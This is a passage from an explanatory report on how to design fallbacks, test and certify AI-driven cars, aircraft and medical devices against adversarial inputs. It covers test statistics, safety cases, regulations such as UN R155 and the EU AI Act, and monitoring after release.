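The count is weak evidence about commercial cars because these planners were open-source and the search relied on access to their code. But Wan and colleagues also describe a video in which traffic cones delayed a Waymo for more than ten minutes without blocking the road. The car's display showed the cones correctly, and remote operators made the problem worse. Wan and colleagues suspect a planning flaw but could not confirm it.

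A sudden stop is more dangerous on a motorway. If a driver at 110 km/h takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs about 113 m to stop. A self-driving car that halts just beyond a bend may leave the driver behind it less distance than that. Wan and colleagues identify motorway exit ramps as another place where an attacker could make emergency braking dangerous.

The safer fallback is usually to slow down, stay in the lane and stop on the hard shoulder or after the next exit. Reaching a shoulder 500 m ahead takes 30 s at 60 km/h, and dead reckoning might keep the car in its lane for only a few of those seconds. The fallback therefore needs its own reliable way of finding the lane, such as a second camera with separate software.

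An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying above its stall speed, using instruments the attacker has not compromised, until it can land. In the Dutch disruption described earlier, seven aircraft lost reliable satellite positioning and landed safely using backup systems. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs low, and without a reliable position it may drift into a building. Landing it immediately is safe only if the ground below is clear.

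An attacker may also keep a machine in its fallback mode by repeating the disturbance, so designers have to plan the return to normal operation. A car might resume once two independent sensors have agreed for several seconds. If it resumes too readily, the attacker can make it start and stop repeatedly, but if it never resumes by itself, one brief disturbance can strand it.

For some medical devices, stopping is the most dangerous choice. A ventilator that stops leaves the patient without air, so its fallback might be to deliver breaths at a fixed rate and sound an alarm. Stopping an insulin pump may prevent an overdose, but a person who makes no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. An attacker could cause this with falsely low glucose readings, which make the pump withhold insulin. A better fallback is to deliver a modest preset dose for a limited time and request a finger-prick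 test. Even the preset dose can be too much for someone whose glucose is already low, so a clinician has to set it for each patient.

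## Judging whether the evidence is enough

Someone, perhaps a regulator, a customer or an engineer inside the company, has to decide whether filters, fallbacks and better-trained models have made a machine safe enough to release. The evidence usually includes many tests in which nothing went wrong.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Suppose a car approaches a dummy pedestrian *n* times and stops every time. If the true collision rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

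*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a system completes a set of test runs without a collision, the 95% upper confidence limit on its collision rate is about 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 collision-free runs, an assessor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the collision rate is below 1%. A single collision in those 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the assessor would need about 470 runs with only one collision to get back to 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the assessor would need about three million collision-free runs.

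The rule also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions the car will meet. If all three hundred runs use one dummy on one dry afternoon, the results apply only to that dummy on dry afternoons.

### When someone chooses the worst case

An attacker breaks that assumption on purpose. Suppose a patch causes a collision in only one of 1,000 combinations of sign position, viewing angle and light. A tester who picks 300 combinations at random, with repeats allowed, has a 74% chance of missing the bad one. If the tester misses it, the measured collision rate is zero, and even the true average is only 0.1%. But an attacker who finds the bad combination can use it every time.

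Attackers can also learn from failure. If each attempt lets an attacker rule out half the remaining combinations, searching 1,000 combinations takes about ten attempts. By comparison, an attacker who blindly repeats an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

The 3/*n* rule is still useful for narrower claims. If the testers fix a pattern in advance and run 300 clean approaches with it in one scenario, they have good evidence about that pattern in that scenario, but little about other patterns. To support a broader claim, they need a stated threat model and a team that knows the defence and tries to defeat it.

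The report should also state how long the team worked, how many queries and physical attempts it made, and what it knew about the design. "No successful attack" means little without this information. An assessor should ask how the results changed as the work went on. If the car was stopping closer and closer to the dummy when the team ran out of time, more testing might have produced a collision.

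Testers should report results separately for each scenario, with the worst one first. Suppose a car hits the dummy three times in 300 runs, divided equally among five scenarios, for an average collision rate of 1%. If all three collisions happened at dusk, the observed rate at dusk is 5%, and with only 60 runs the true rate could plausibly be as high as 12%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1% in every scenario, testers need 300 runs without a collision in each, or 1,500 in all.

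### Building a safety case

A safety case brings this evidence together. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines it as a structured argument, based on evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. The example below is for the car that needs 21 m to stop from 50 km/h.

1. The claim. "The car is secure" is too vague to test. A better claim is that, on dry city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h, a printed pattern will make the car hit a pedestrian in fewer than 1% of approaches.

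2. The threat model. The attacker can put up one pattern of up to one square metre, owns the same model of car and can study it for a month. The case names the attacks it leaves out, such as lasers and network intrusion, and says where the company deals with them.

3. The closed-loop tests. These follow the procedure set out earlier for testing the whole loop, using the strongest pattern the testers found.

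4. The evidence for each defence. This shows results with the defence on and off, the outcome of adaptive attacks, the false-alarm rate and the delay the defence adds. If the case relies on two defences failing independently, it has to show that they don't share a sensor, a model or training data.

5. The remaining assumptions. One might be that the brakes can slow the car at 7 m/s². If worn tyres reduce that to 5 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 21 to 26 m, and tests built around 21 m no longer support the claim.

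6. Monitoring after release. The case says which events the company will record, who will examine them and which findings would reopen the argument.

An assessor can then compare the steps. For example, the threat model might include patterns placed anywhere beside the road, while the tests covered only patterns on stop signs. Each step could look sound on its own, but the tests would support only part of the claim.

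### Signs of a weak case

A weak case often contains real results that answer an easier question.

| What the case offers | What it leaves open | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector resists 95% of attacks" | Whether the other 5% cause a collision | Outcomes of complete approaches |
| "All the published attacks failed" | Whether an attack made for this product would work | Attempts by a team that knows the design, with its budget |
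| "The alarm catches 98% of attacks" | How often it sounds when there is no attack | False alarms per hour, and what the car does after each one |
| "No collisions in 10,000 simulated runs" | Whether the simulated sensors and brakes behave like the real ones | Some of the same runs on a track |

The simulation result is the easiest to overrate because it comes from 10,000 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, it puts an upper bound of 0.03% on the collision rate, but only for the simulated car. If the simulator makes printed colours too dull, that error affects every run. The UN's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, includes a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible.

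### What the rules for road vehicles require

The main standards and regulations set no common number for how well a machine must resist manipulated inputs, and some don't mention them.

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a working camera cannot pick out a pedestrian in dark clothes. An adversarial patch exploits a similar weakness, but ISO 21448 leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards.

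ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI. Its scope covers output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but does not list attacks. It helps a manufacturer build an assurance argument for a particular project, much like the safety case above, rather than setting detailed requirements. ISO has listed the specification as due for revision since February 2026.

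UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) covers attacks on vehicles, and manufacturers must satisfy it to get a vehicle type approved in countries that apply it. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security vendor VicOne. Manufacturers widely meet it by using the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434, which sets out how to manage cybersecurity risk but does not prescribe particular technologies.

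Regulation 155 lists several kinds of manipulated input as threats, including false satellite-positioning messages, interference with sensors, and tampering with the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. It mentions neither AI nor adversarial examples, but a manufacturer still cannot ignore adversarial examples, because its risk assessment must also cover any other relevant risk.

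Some of the listed countermeasures fit these threats poorly. For interference with sensors, the regulation lists security controls on systems with remote access, which would not stop an attack that uses a laser or a sticker. If a listed measure is not sufficient, the manufacturer must find another. Elsewhere, the regulation suggests comparing data from different sources, which is better suited to sensor deception. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022) records that a 2022 UN workshop concluded the threat list should not become a checklist.

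Before approval, the manufacturer must carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing", and the authority checks a sample of the security measures on a vehicle. The regulation sets no numerical threshold for "sufficient". Each authority decides what minimum performance to accept and reports it to the other authorities through a shared database, so any thresholds can differ between countries.

The UN adopted its newest rules, which cover fully driverless vehicles, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The Global Technical Regulation requires a safety case and tests in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair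 of the group that drafted the rules said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail criteria.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, which the Act calls adversarial examples, and tampering with training data.

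The article sets no threshold for any of these. It requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not how often attacks succeed. A buyer could therefore receive an accuracy figure that describes only normal conditions. The Commission has to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in the article and is intended to inform that work.

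Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the supporting standards were late. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I.

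Most of the Act, including Article 15, does not apply directly to cars, because they fall under Section B of Annex I. But Article 107, which DATUREX's *Amendment to Regulation (EU) 2018/858* reproduces, requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain vehicle-approval rules for AI safety components. A carmaker therefore has to monitor the approval rules as well as the Act.

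The July 2026 amendment moved machinery, which includes factory robots, into Section B too. The Commission must write equivalent protections into the machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

### Guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance for operators of power stations and waterworks. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine come from seven countries. It tells operators to include adversarial inputs and data poisoning in their threat models and lists prompt injection as a risk.

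Testing should start on purpose-built test equipment, then move to realistic systems that are not in service, including ones with real hardware in the loop. The AI should go into the working plant for further tests only after these stages. Operators should also set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional control. The agencies add that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings.

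The guidance leaves the operator to set those thresholds. Its worked example, an AI system that predicts generator failures, has numerical targets for downtime (25% lower) and maintenance costs (15% lower), but leaves a safety requirement vague by saying only that false alarms should be "rare". Elsewhere, the agencies ask operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real events, which matters because real attacks are rare.

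### Are fixed thresholds premature?

ISO argues that AI in vehicles has too many uses, and changes too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk. The history of lidar attacks supports this. A rule written in 2020 might have required lidars to withstand 200 false points, about the most that attackers could then add. By 2023 that attack was obsolete, so a certificate of compliance would not have shown that a lidar could withstand newer ones.

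A threshold can apply to the outcome instead of the attack. A regulator could require that a car have no collisions in 300 approaches per scenario when tested against the strongest pattern an independent team finds in 30 days. The rule would not have to name attack methods, because the team would use new ones as they appeared. With five scenarios and ten minutes per approach, the final runs would take 250 hours of track time, which is a substantial cost but a small one for a car sold in large numbers.

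Such a test would depend on the team's skill, and a manufacturer might look for a lenient team, so regulators would have to choose or accredit the teams. But without a common threshold, a manufacturer can have a large say in both the test and the pass mark, and two products are hard to compare. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA supports the new UN rules but calls them a beginning, not a final validation of the technology.

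The reply is stronger for narrow dangers, such as a hidden stop sign or pedestrian, because engineers can define the unsafe outcome and repeat the test. ISO's caution is more convincing for a home robot run by a language model, because nobody can yet list the situations a test should cover. Even for that robot, a regulator could require developers to publish their threat model, the attackers' budget and the worst result.

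### Monitoring after release

Approval depends on what testers knew at the time, but attackers can keep working for as long as the product is in use. Dede and colleagues recommended in 2021 that robustness checks continue throughout an AI component's life. UNECE's Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to monitor continually, including vehicles already on the road, and to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. They must report the results at least once a year and confirm that their protections still work. They must also notify the authority of changes that affect a vehicle's cybersecurity, which may lead to new tests.

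A log that records no attacks is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a fleet makes a million journeys and the company recognises no attacks. If it would recognise every attack, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of three attacks per million journeys. If it would recognise only one in ten, the limit rises to 30 per million. Neither limit can be relied on after someone publishes a new attack or finds a reason to use one.

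Monitoring therefore has to collect evidence that an attacker could otherwise remove. A car could save its raw camera and lidar data for the 30 seconds around any hard braking, sensor disagreement or late detection. These recordings also capture passers-by, so the company needs to limit who can view the data and how long to keep it.

Comparing errors across cars can reveal more than examining one car at a time. Random errors should be scattered across a city, except where the light is difficult or the layout is unusual. If five cars misjudge the same junction on Tuesday and none did on Monday, someone should inspect the junction. The company should decide before release how to respond in such cases, for example by routing the fleet around the junction until the inspection is complete.
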